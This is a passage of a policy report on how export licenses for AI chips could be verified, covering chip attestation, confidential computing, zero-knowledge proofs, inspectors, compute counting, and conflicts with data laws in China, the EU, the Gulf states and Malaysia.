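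Some installed chips may need only new firmware. Shavit notes that Nvidia once used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards, so manufacturers have some experience controlling what a chip may do. For chips without the necessary security features, Shavit suggests permanently attaching each one to a host processor that has them. That could be practical for a new server but expensive for 50,000 chips already in racks.

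None of this evidence covers chips missing from the list. If a company has 10,000 undeclared H200s in another building, it can complete 10^26 operations in 293 days while every inspection of its declared fleet finds no prohibited training. Inspectors would have to find the building, perhaps from its electricity use, or trace the missing chips through sales records. Governments may not know the location of chips sold before any directory existed.

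Shavit expected older chips to matter less as newer ones became faster. If the frontier grows as in the earlier illustration, those 10,000 H200s would need about ten years to match the largest runs of late 2026. Unlisted old chips are therefore a bigger threat to a fixed limit of 10^26 than to one that rises with the frontier.

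## Attestation that keeps customers' data private

An inspector with access to the evidence described so far would learn much more than whether a licensee had kept its promises. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on rented chips stores patient records there. A developer's weights may be the most valuable thing it owns. A bank's prompts can reveal which deals its staff are working on. Billing records are sensitive too, because a customer that triples its rental in a month is probably about to launch something.

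### What a license check needs to learn

Many license conditions can be checked with yes-or-no questions, such as whether any training run exceeded 10^26 operations or whether companies from D:5 countries used more than 12 million TPP. The data center needs detailed records to answer them, but the government needs only the answers and a good reason to believe them. The Institute for Progress's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* argues that such checks could let the United States export chips widely and still have "fine-grained guarantees" about their use.

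The January 2026 policy on H200 sales requires the exporter to supply a list of remote users, which is more information than necessary. A program inside the data center could instead compare the customer list with the government's lists and report only the matches. This would keep lawful customers' names private, but the program would miss a barred company renting through an unknown front, which an official reading the full list might notice.

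Limits on copying weights and on military use are harder to reduce to a yes or no, because the chips' records don't settle them.

A series of yes-or-no answers can also reveal how much computation a run used. If BIS could ask whether the run had passed 5 × 10^25 operations, then 7.5 × 10^25, and so on, each answer would halve the remaining range. Ten questions would narrow the total to a range of about 10^23 operations, or 0.1% of the 10^26 threshold. A license should therefore specify the question and how often BIS may ask it.

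### How attestation works on an Nvidia chip

In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement about its identity and software, and someone elsewhere checks the signature. Nvidia has offered this since the H100 as part of confidential computing, which protects data from the machine's owner even while the chip is processing it. The aim was commercial, to let companies rent chips without having to trust the cloud provider.

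Nvidia has published few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how the system works on an H100 by intercepting messages between its components. A check goes roughly like this:

1. During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip. Only a security processor on the chip can use it.
2. When the chip starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware. It then combines its secret with measurements of that firmware (hashes, the fingerprints described earlier) to create a second key for signing reports.
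3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates linking the signing key to Nvidia. It uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the one on the server, and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the others.
4. The verifier sends a challenge containing a new random number. The chip has to include this number in its answer, so the operator can't reuse an old report.
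5. The chip returns a signed report with 64 measurements of its firmware and settings.
6. The verifier compares these with reference values from Nvidia. If any of them differs, the chip fails.

The chip's report doesn't cover the customer's software. Nvidia's system works only alongside an Intel or AMD processor that can run a protected virtual machine, a sealed-off computer within the server. That processor signs a separate measurement of the software loaded into the virtual machine at launch. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the Nvidia chip releases the session keys only after the attestation checks succeed. From then on, the system protects the weights, prompts and answers in memory and on the links between chips.

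The operator can still learn a little about the customer's activity. Gu and colleagues found that the server encrypted the content of commands to the chip but left most of the accompanying information readable, including the status of each command. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

### What a valid report leaves open

If all 10,000 chips in a data center pass attestation, the verifier knows that they are genuine, that they were running approved firmware at the time of the check, and what software each virtual machine started with. But developers use the same general-purpose software to train models and to run them, so the software's fingerprint usually doesn't show which the customer was doing. A license could require a program that can only run models. Its fingerprint would then indicate that the customer wasn't training, at least if the program couldn't load other code later.

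A valid report covers only one chip at one time. Gu and colleagues note that a change to the confidential-computing setting takes effect when the chip is next reset. An operator could therefore pass a check, then restart the chip in ordinary mode and train any model it wanted. The verifier would have to send challenges at unpredictable times and count any period when a chip didn't respond as unexplained chip time.

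Confidential computing can also make enforcement harder, because it hides a customer's work from the data center's operator, who might otherwise notice a forbidden training run. If BIS wanted both privacy and a check on training, the monitoring program would have to run inside the protected area with the customer's work, and the customer would have to accept it.

### A trusted program that reports only a verdict

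The government and the data center can agree on a monitoring program whose source code both can read. The program runs in protected hardware, examines the confidential records and outputs only "pass" or "fail". Attestation lets the government verify that the data center is running the agreed version. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a similar arrangement for testing models, in which the regulator can't see the model and the developer can't see the tests.

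The program's verdict is reliable only if the records it reads are accurate. If the operator supplies the job log, the program may be adding up false numbers. The records therefore have to come from the chips themselves, and from every chip, because a large training run is spread over thousands of them.

Everyone also has to trust the chipmaker. Nvidia holds the root certificate and publishes the reference values, and much of the code is secret. The Chinese government might reasonably doubt that an American company would refuse a US government request to change the program. The US government also has to worry about operators. Cloud customers use confidential computing to protect themselves from an operator who might spy on them, but in a license check the operator and the customer may be working together, and they can open up a server in private for months.

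In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that undermined some attestation systems. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed their products to withstand such attacks. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia's design doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks either.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a sturdier design called flexHEG. The manufacturer would seal each AI chip, or a group of them, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks and signs claims about the work done on the AI chips. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the signing key and could permanently disable the chip. The second processors could combine their records into a single claim, for example that training a model took fewer than a stated number of operations, without revealing the actual number.

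Even this design would leave the problem of undeclared chips unsolved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers chips that would block forbidden work wherever they are used, but making them tamper-proof enough is a major technical challenge.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private data it used. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights and data so that nobody can swap them later. It then turns the calculation into a very large set of equations, which the verifier tests with random challenges that a false answer would almost certainly fail. Because the proof relies on mathematics, the verifier doesn't have to trust a chipmaker.

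The verifier can check a proof quickly, but the developer needs much longer to produce it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the proof has to account for every intermediate value, and that many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long, while AI chips are built for 8- or 16-bit numbers. Proving one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total. The work fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

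Researchers have mostly proved small pieces of training. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reviews early systems, many of which handled only simple statistical models. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call proving the whole training of a large language model "prohibitively expensive". Their own system proves how well a finished model predicts text that an auditor chooses, but not how many operations the training took. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which proves that a particular model produced a particular answer.

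| System | What it proves | Size of model | Reported proving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkDL | One training update | 10 million weights | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | One training update | VGG-11, an older image-recognition network | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step that changes a small add-on to the model | 3 to 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on chosen text (main operations only) | 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 seconds |
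| zkLLMPoT | The same | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |
| FlashProve | A model's answer | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token | About 110 tokens per second |

The researchers used different hardware and proved different things, so the times are not directly comparable, but all are far too slow for enforcing a training limit. VeriLoRA's proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the fine-tuning step. At that ratio, 10,000 H200s that needed 293 days for a run of 10^26 operations would need about 800 years to prove it. FlashProve's overhead is much lower, at 72 to 94 times ordinary inference. Even if training could be proved at 72 times, the proof for the same run would take 58 years.

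FlashProve could be useful sooner for checking an operator's claim that its chips were running a model. Proving one randomly chosen answer in every thousand would require about 7% to 9% more computation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says such proofs could contribute to "verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements".

A proof covers only the calculation that the developer chose to prove. Even if proofs were faster, somebody would still have to account for the rest of the chips' time.

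Proving a claim about the chips' records would take less computation than proving one about the training. If each chip signed a count of its operations, the data center could prove that it had records from every listed chip and that no run's total exceeded the limit. This would require adding perhaps a few million numbers instead of repeating 10^26 operations. The proof would replace the trusted program that does the adding, but everyone would still have to trust the counters.

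### A neutral inspector on site

The third approach uses a human inspector whom both governments agree on. The inspector examines the records inside the data center, on a computer that never leaves it, and takes away only a verdict. The inspector can also rerun samples of the declared work there, so the weights and data stay in the building.

Human inspection works with chips that companies already own. Inspectors can also notice things that would never appear in a signed report, such as an unlisted room full of servers or a new cable between two clusters, and can ask staff about odd results. But they can be bribed or pressured, and they will still remember how a developer arranged its training run when they start their next job.

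Sensors can reduce how much the inspector has to see. Kimpson's monitor recognized training from a chip's electric current alone, even under five kinds of disguise. But it could miss hidden training if the operator had secretly trained a model while the monitor was learning what normal work looks like.

According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, the lack of detail in such measurements can be an advantage when governments worry about losing trade secrets. Operators may also fear that the sensor itself is a spying device, but publishing its design could help reassure them. Reports from hardware inside an adversary's data center are probably not enough on their own against a well-funded government, according to the account. Outside measurements would make cheating harder.

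### Checking a limit of 10^26 operations

A hypothetical data center in Brazil has a license that forbids any training run above 10^26 operations. Its chips have protected counters, which today's H200s lack. A developer trains one model there under three contracts over about 16 months. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, each H200 does about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day.

| Contract | Chips | Days | Operations | Running total |
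| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 6,000 | 150 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| Second | 8,000 | 180 | 4.9 × 10^25 | 8.0 × 10^25 |
| Third | 4,000 | 160 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 1.02 × 10^26 |

Each contract is well below the limit, but together they exceed it on day 147 of the third contract. To catch this, each chip signs a record of the operations it did for a job, along with fingerprints of the weights at the start and the end. A counting program in protected hardware looks for jobs that start with the weights another job ended with, and adds up their operations. It could privately warn the developer at 9 × 10^25 operations, about halfway through the third contract, while there is still time to stop.

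| Party | What it can see | What stays hidden from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Its own data, weights and running total | Other customers' work |
| Data center operator | Who rented which chips, and for how long | Data, weights and prompts |
| Counting program | Operation counts and fingerprints for every job | Data, prompts and readable weights |
| Nvidia | Which chips' certificates someone is checking | What the chips computed |
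| Exporter | The verdict, if the license requires it | Everything else |
| BIS | The verdict, the program's fingerprint, the chips and dates covered | Customers' names, totals, data and weights |

The developer could try to hide the link between contracts by slightly changing the weights between them, since even a tiny change produces a completely different fingerprint. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions disguised weights as an unsolved problem. The program could address the simplest version of this tactic by requiring every job to start from either new random weights or weights with a signed history. For a published model such as Kimi K2, it could start the count at the publicly estimated total of 3 × 10^24 operations.

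The program has no basis for answering yes or no about weights that arrive from another site with no history, so it needs a third verdict, "incomplete". It should give the same verdict if some chips sent no records, because an operator could otherwise pass by switching off the counters on the chips it wanted to hide.

BIS can learn from a "fail" or "incomplete" verdict that something may be wrong, but not who was responsible. The license could let a neutral inspector open only the records for that run. Customers would know in advance when someone might look at their work, and BIS wouldn't have to choose between ignoring a bad result and demanding all the records.

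### What is available in 2026

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a working product. Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). A small program that the operator installs on each server sends readings such as power use, temperature and utilization to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia published the program's source code so customers can check what it collects. The program can't change settings, and Nvidia says its chips have no tracking hardware or "kill switches".

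Fleet Intelligence also runs attestation daily or on demand and gives each chip a pass or fail. Nvidia supports this for its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not for Hopper chips, which include the H200. BIS therefore couldn't use it to check the chips it has licensed for China, even if Beijing allowed the reports to leave the country.

The software is free and voluntary, and Nvidia designed it to find faults rather than forbidden training. But it collects some of the same kinds of readings that Rahman and Tajdari used to tell training from other work, so Nvidia might be able to detect training too if the readings are frequent enough. That would help with enforcement. But Nvidia's servers also hold information about how busy its customers are, which is part of what a private compliance check is supposed to protect.

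FlexHEG is at an earlier stage. ARIA, the UK government's agency for high-risk research, commissioned a three-part study of the idea. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets out the technical options for building it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Nvidia's Hopper system as the most relevant existing technology for attesting what AI chips are doing, because the protected area is on the AI chip itself, but still rates this use as needing research and development.

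The AViD workshop account also says that current confidential computing is generally unsuitable for large-scale training, or for running the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. It reports that research groups are trying to extend zero-knowledge proofs to the amount of computing used in training, and that RAND and two companies, Amodo and Lucid Computing, were hiring people to build prototypes. A RAND researcher proposed a method that might not require replacing any hardware. The verifier would test what a machine holds in its memory, or have it prove that it has erased its memory, and use the result to help establish what the data center is doing.

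*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools "aren't ready to deploy today". On this view, a treaty to pause training would probably have to shut data centers down and rely on inspectors and satellites. An export license requires less certainty than a treaty because BIS can refuse the next shipment if it becomes suspicious.

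Attestation also depends on signatures being impossible to forge, which recently became less certain. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that US agencies said on December 2, 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the government's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for digital signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. If a chipmaker relied on such a curve, a forger might be able to sign convincing reports for altered chips, or for chips that don't exist. Some zero-knowledge proofs also use elliptic curves, while others rely on hashes. Chipmakers can update much of their software, but they can't replace a key burned into a chip at the factory.

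## Compliance data and the importing country's laws

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether anyone could track its H20 chips or shut them down from abroad. Weeks earlier, US officials had agreed to license H20 sales to China. A monitoring system that works well and protects customers' data is still of little use to BIS if the importing country forbids companies to run it or send its results abroad.

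### The summons over the H20

The regulator demanded that Nvidia explain the chip's "backdoor" risks, meaning hidden ways into it, and asked for supporting materials. According to Xinhua (2025), the regulator pointed out that some US lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had called the technology for tracking and remote shutdown mature. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia denied its chips had backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them".

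Both statements could be true, because a technology can be mature without being in the H20. Nvidia's denial also did not rule out location software that a chip's owner chooses to install, since a function the owner knows about is not a backdoor.

By August 12, Chinese authorities had sent notices to various companies discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The notices may have had other causes too, such as Beijing's wish to rely less on US technology.

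The regulator cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as the basis for the summons, according to TRT World. It was therefore willing to treat a foreign company's ability to locate a chip as a data security problem, even though it did not allege that any data had left China.

### The Chip Security Act

The lawmakers' proposal was the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by July the bill was set to go into the Senate's version of the annual defense policy bill, along with two other export control bills aimed at China. It was still not law in mid-November. Rehman (2026) wrote in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that negotiations over the defense bill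 were continuing and that the final text was due in December.

The March version, which Rehman quotes, gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes abroad. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. Commerce could choose among several methods, including on-site audits, company statements and signals from the chips themselves, though people often describe this as a tracking requirement.

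These methods would raise different legal problems abroad. A signal from the chip sends data out of the country, and an audit requires inspectors to enter it. A company's own statement does neither, but it is the easiest to falsify. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, so a company could remove evidence before the auditors arrived.

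In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

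A location signal works by timing. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so the round trip sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200,000 km/s ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. It could be in Singapore but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometers away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but the owner can't make it seem closer unless somebody has copied its signing key.

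Even a perfect location check doesn't show what a chip is running. A chip in the right building in Kuala Lumpur would pass while helping to train a model for a Chinese military laboratory. The check is even less useful for H200s that BIS has licensed for Shenzhen, because they are supposed to be in China.

The bill also requires a report to BIS if, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs, a mechanism "fail[s]" to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. If a foreign government blocked the signals, every affected chip could become reportable, even if none had moved. Commerce would then have to decide whether to treat a failure caused by compliance with local law as a sign of smuggling.

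The March version would give Commerce a year, instead of the original 180 days, to set up both the basic mechanisms and the reports. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and could then take another two to require them. The bill would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported chip.

### China's limits on disclosure

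Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the Chinese authorities' approval. It covers data of every kind, even a list of serial numbers. The maximum fine for a company is 1 million yuan (about $140,000), or 5 million if the consequences are serious, in which case the authorities can also revoke its business license.

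It isn't clear whether BIS counts as a law enforcement body when it reviews a license application. BIS's licensing officers are not police, and the applicant approaches them voluntarily. But BIS also employs agents who investigate export crimes, and they could use what the licensing officers receive. Sending the data to the exporter first might not help if everyone knows the exporter will pass it to BIS.

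Other Chinese rules apply regardless of who receives the data. A company must pass a government security assessment before sending "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or the public interest, abroad. Detailed records of a large AI cluster might qualify. If a company relies on consent to handle personal information, the Personal Information Protection Law generally requires it to get people's separate consent before sending their information abroad. That law also has its own version of the Article 36 approval requirement.

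China also has blocking rules, which discourage companies from obeying certain foreign laws. The Commerce Ministry issued them in January 2021. They require a Chinese company to report within 30 days if a foreign law stops it from doing normal business with a company in a third country. The ministry can then forbid compliance with that law, though companies may apply for an exemption. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access seems to be the kind of law the ministry meant to cover, since it can stop a company in Shanghai from renting chips in Malaysia.

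The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 forbids organizations and individuals to carry out, or help carry out, foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens or companies, and lets the injured party sue in a Chinese court. If a Chinese data center screened its customers against the US Entity List and turned one away, that customer could sue, arguing that the data center had helped enforce a discriminatory measure. The Chinese court would then decide whether to accept the defense that the data center was only keeping a contract.

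### The European Union

Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) concerns foreign court judgments and administrative decisions that require a company to hand over personal data. EU countries may recognize or enforce them only under an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Without such an agreement, a company may still be able to transfer the data on one of the GDPR's other grounds. The maximum fine for an unlawful transfer is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

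The GDPR protects people rather than companies. The name of a Chinese corporation that rents chips in Poland isn't personal data, but the name and email address of the engineer who manages its account are. Job logs often contain usernames and network addresses, which can also identify individuals.

Article 32 of the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, fills part of the gap for business data. It requires cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU when the disclosure would conflict with EU or national law, such as trade secret law. If no international agreement covers a foreign order that would cause such a conflict, the company may comply only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific and proportionate and allows a court there to review the company's objections. Even then, the company may provide only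 the minimum amount of data and must usually tell the customer first.

A demand for one suspect's records might meet these conditions. A standing duty to report every customer each quarter would be less likely to meet them, because it isn't linked to any particular suspicion.

BIS could argue that neither article applies to a license condition, because a Polish data center chooses to buy American chips and accepts the reporting duty in exchange for a license. This argument seems reasonable before the purchase, but once the chips are running and BIS can punish the data center for not reporting, the condition looks much more like an administrative decision requiring disclosure. The GDPR's general limits on transfers apply whether or not this argument succeeds.

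The EU also has a blocking statute, but it doesn't cover the chip rules. It applies only to the foreign laws it lists, mainly US sanctions on Cuba and Iran.

### The Gulf states and Malaysia

The UAE's federal data protection law of 2021 restricts transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. One exception allows a transfer if the person expressly consents and it doesn't conflict with the country's security or public interest. Financial free zones in Abu Dhabi and Dubai have their own data protection laws, so a data center's obligations can depend on where in the country it is registered. For G42, the agreements between the US and UAE governments probably matter more than any of these laws, because the UAE has accepted joint oversight of the company's chips.

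Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law lets organizations send personal data abroad to fulfill an agreement to which the kingdom is a party. Transfers must not harm national security or other vital interests, and should include only the minimum data necessary. If the US and Saudi governments put Humain's reporting duties in a formal agreement, that agreement could provide the legal basis for sending the data.

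Of these countries, Malaysia restricts sharing a list of corporate customers the least. Its Personal Data Protection Act covers individuals' data in commercial transactions. Since April 2025 the Act has allowed transfers of that data to countries with similar laws or adequate protection, and to other countries on grounds such as consent. A data center that reports a Chinese customer's name to BIS faces more risk from the confidentiality clause in its contract with that customer than from the Act, because the customer could sue for breach.

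Malaysia's government has a separate interest in where the chips go. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit to export, transship or transit advanced American AI chips. Malaysian officials could therefore collect some of the same data as BIS under their own law, and share it with BIS if both governments wanted to.

Companies in Malaysia will have to produce more information in any case because of the November 2026 rule. It requires data centers to check who owns their customers, and Morrison Foerster notes that it also makes suppliers report the chips they send without a license to American companies in Malaysia.

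### Which data is hardest to send

The legal risk depends heavily on what BIS asks for. The rankings in this table are judgments based on the laws above and apply best outside China.

| Data | What it shows about training | Legal risk | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serial numbers and location | Nothing, apart from which chips exist and where | Low | Security rules, if the site is sensitive |
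| Aggregate usage | Whether the fleet did enough work for a large run | Low to moderate | Trade secrets, if one customer uses most of the site |
| Customer identities | Who could have done the training | Moderate | Contracts, and privacy law for individual customers |
| Job-level logs | Which chips worked together, when and for whom | High | Trade secrets, and personal data in the logs |
| Content (weights, prompts and training data) | What the customer trained, and on what | Very high | Privacy, medical and banking secrecy, and trade secrets |

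In China, the differences in the ranking are much smaller, because Article 36 applies to all stored data. A record's content would still affect whether the authorities approved its release. They might approve serial numbers that Nvidia already has from its sales records, for example, but not a log of what Tencent's customers ran last month.

The safest data to send is also the least useful for checking a limit on training. For a small fleet, aggregate usage is the best compromise because a low enough total rules out a large training run without identifying anyone. For a large fleet, BIS would need at least some information about individual jobs.

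### A data center asked to name its customers

Suppose a cloud company in Shenzhen wants to buy 5,000 H200s, and 300 businesses and 40 independent researchers plan to rent them. All 340 are in China, so under the January 2026 policy the exporter has to give BIS a list of their names. BIS tells exporters to get the information from the data center or from another party to the transaction that has it. The cloud company stores its customer records in Shenzhen and has promised in its contracts to keep them confidential.

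| The company's choice | Under the US policy | Under Chinese law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send all 340 names at once | The exporter can complete the certification | A possible breach of both data laws |
| Send only the 300 businesses | The list is incomplete, and an exporter that knew this would be making a false statement | Less risk over personal data, but Article 36 may still apply |
| Send nothing | BIS presumes denial | No breach |
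| Ask the Chinese authorities first | BIS can start its review if the exporter commits to certify before export | No breach if they approve |

The last choice is the best, because the Chinese approval doesn't have to come before the license application. The researchers would probably have to consent too. But the company can't control how long the authorities take, and a new customer who signs up after the approval might require another approval.

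The Chinese government already approves each purchase of H200s, so it could approve disclosure of the customer list at the same time. The conflict of laws is then mostly a political choice, because officials can allow the disclosure when they want the chips and cite the Data Security Law to block it when they don't. Nvidia shipped licensed H200s to China in 2026, so either some data centers found an acceptable way to name their users or BIS accepted less than its published policy requires, but the public record doesn't show which.

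US authorities would be unlikely to excuse the company if it promised a list and then said that Chinese law forbade it to deliver. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that American courts could order a company to produce evidence even though a French law forbade handing it over. That case concerned a lawsuit rather than an export license, but BIS has even more freedom because it can refuse the next shipment.

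The same request would be easier to satisfy elsewhere. A Malaysian data center could put a disclosure clause in its contracts. A Polish one could replace engineers' names with company names, so that little personal data remained, and then check whether the list of companies was a trade secret.

### Consent and local processing

The simplest remedy is for customers to agree in their contracts that the data center may report certain facts to BIS. This deals with confidentiality clauses and helps under privacy laws such as Malaysia's and the UAE's. It also warns customers about the reporting, so some with something to hide may go elsewhere.

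Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given and a person can withdraw it at any time, so it is a poor basis for a permanent reporting duty. A corporate customer also can't consent on behalf of its employees. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law protects the state's control over data as well as the customer's privacy, so a customer can't waive it.

Another option is to keep the records in the country and send BIS only the conclusion. A statement that no training run exceeded 10^26 operations contains no personal data and few trade secrets, so EU law should pose few problems. In China, the statement could still count as data stored there, but the authorities would have less reason to refuse the transfer because they could see what was leaving.

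A "fail" result would bring the problem back, because someone would then have to open the underlying records. The license should therefore say in which country the records may be opened and what happens if the local government objects. One workable term would have BIS suspend further shipments until a mutually acceptable inspector has examined the run. BIS could then respond even without the customer's name.

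### Auditors and agreements between governments

A local auditor can examine records that cannot legally leave the country, but BIS then has to trust someone the host government can pressure. A joint team is more credible, and US regulators have some experience negotiating one with China.

For more than a decade, Chinese authorities prevented the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States, from fully inspecting audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges unless the board got access. The board and the Chinese authorities signed an agreement in August 2022. The board's inspectors worked in Hong Kong that autumn, chose which audits to examine, and reported in December that they had received complete access for the first time.

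In a similar case, BIS announced in October 2022 that it would restrict a company's imports if a foreign government prevented an inspection of the company for long enough, and that it could eventually put the company on the Entity List. By December, China's Commerce Ministry had helped arrange enough inspections for BIS to remove more than 20 Chinese companies from its list of unverified buyers.

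Both cases suggest that China will accept inspections when refusing would deprive its companies of something they need. BIS has less leverage over AI chips, at least for now, because Beijing has been holding back imports of H200s. The inspectors in 2022 also looked at accounts and shipped goods, which are much less sensitive than a record of what a Chinese company trained, especially if the company also works for the government.

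An agreement between governments is legally the strongest remedy, since the GDPR, the Data Act and Saudi law all recognize such agreements as a basis for disclosure. Existing legal assistance treaties usually cover requests in particular investigations, so routine reports would need a new agreement.

The United States solved a comparable problem for taxes. FATCA, a 2010 law, required foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans, but many banks would have broken their own countries' privacy or secrecy laws by reporting to Washington. Under the most common type of agreement that followed, banks report to their own government, which passes the information to the US tax authority. A chip agreement could work the same way. A Malaysian data center would report to a Malaysian ministry under a Malaysian law, and the ministry would send BIS the agreed data.

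This arrangement makes the host government responsible for the reports, which is a drawback if that government doesn't want to find violations. It would also let that government see which companies rent chips and how many they rent, and some customers may fear their own government more than BIS. FATCA worked partly because banks everywhere needed access to the American financial system. Data centers need Nvidia's chips almost as badly today, but they'll need them less if Chinese alternatives improve.

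A draft Global AI Hub Law, which Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published in April 2025, would let the kingdom agree with another country that that country's laws apply to data in certain Saudi data centers. With such an agreement, the United States could check those data centers much as it would check one at home. Few governments are likely to offer this much, and Saudi officials designed the law to attract foreign customers rather than to verify what Humain trains.

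### Two views of sovereignty

American supporters of reporting duties argue that the United States controls technology its companies developed and may refuse to sell it. A buyer who accepts a reporting duty therefore loses nothing it was entitled to, and a government that dislikes the terms can tell its companies to buy something else. They add that the duty should apply wherever the chips go, because a model trained in Johor can help a foreign army as much as one trained in Texas.

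Importing governments have a duty to protect the data centers on their territory and their citizens' data inside them. A country that runs its hospitals and banks on imported chips also has good reason to worry about who can locate those chips or turn them off. Chow reported that Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said Beijing rejected "inserting negative content about China" into the defense bill. In the H20 case, China's internet regulator complained more specifically that tracking functions would threaten Chinese users' security.

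The US government has acted on the same worry. In January 2025, BIS banned the sale of cars with certain Chinese or Russian software and communications equipment, partly because a foreign government might use them to collect data about Americans or control the cars remotely. Chinese officials are probably at least as worried about American hardware in their data centers.

The comparison isn't exact, because a published reporting program that a data center can inspect is less threatening than hidden access, and the quoted text of the Chip Security Act requires a way to verify diversion, not a way to shut chips down. The United States could make that distinction more convincing by writing it into the license, listing the data that leaves the country and promising not to use the mechanism for anything else. Beijing would still have to trust that a later firmware update hadn't changed what the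 mechanism did.

Smaller countries are less able to refuse than China is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" of the November rule, but it doesn't say whether that includes a country whose courts use an ordinary privacy law to stop a data center from sending BIS its customer list.
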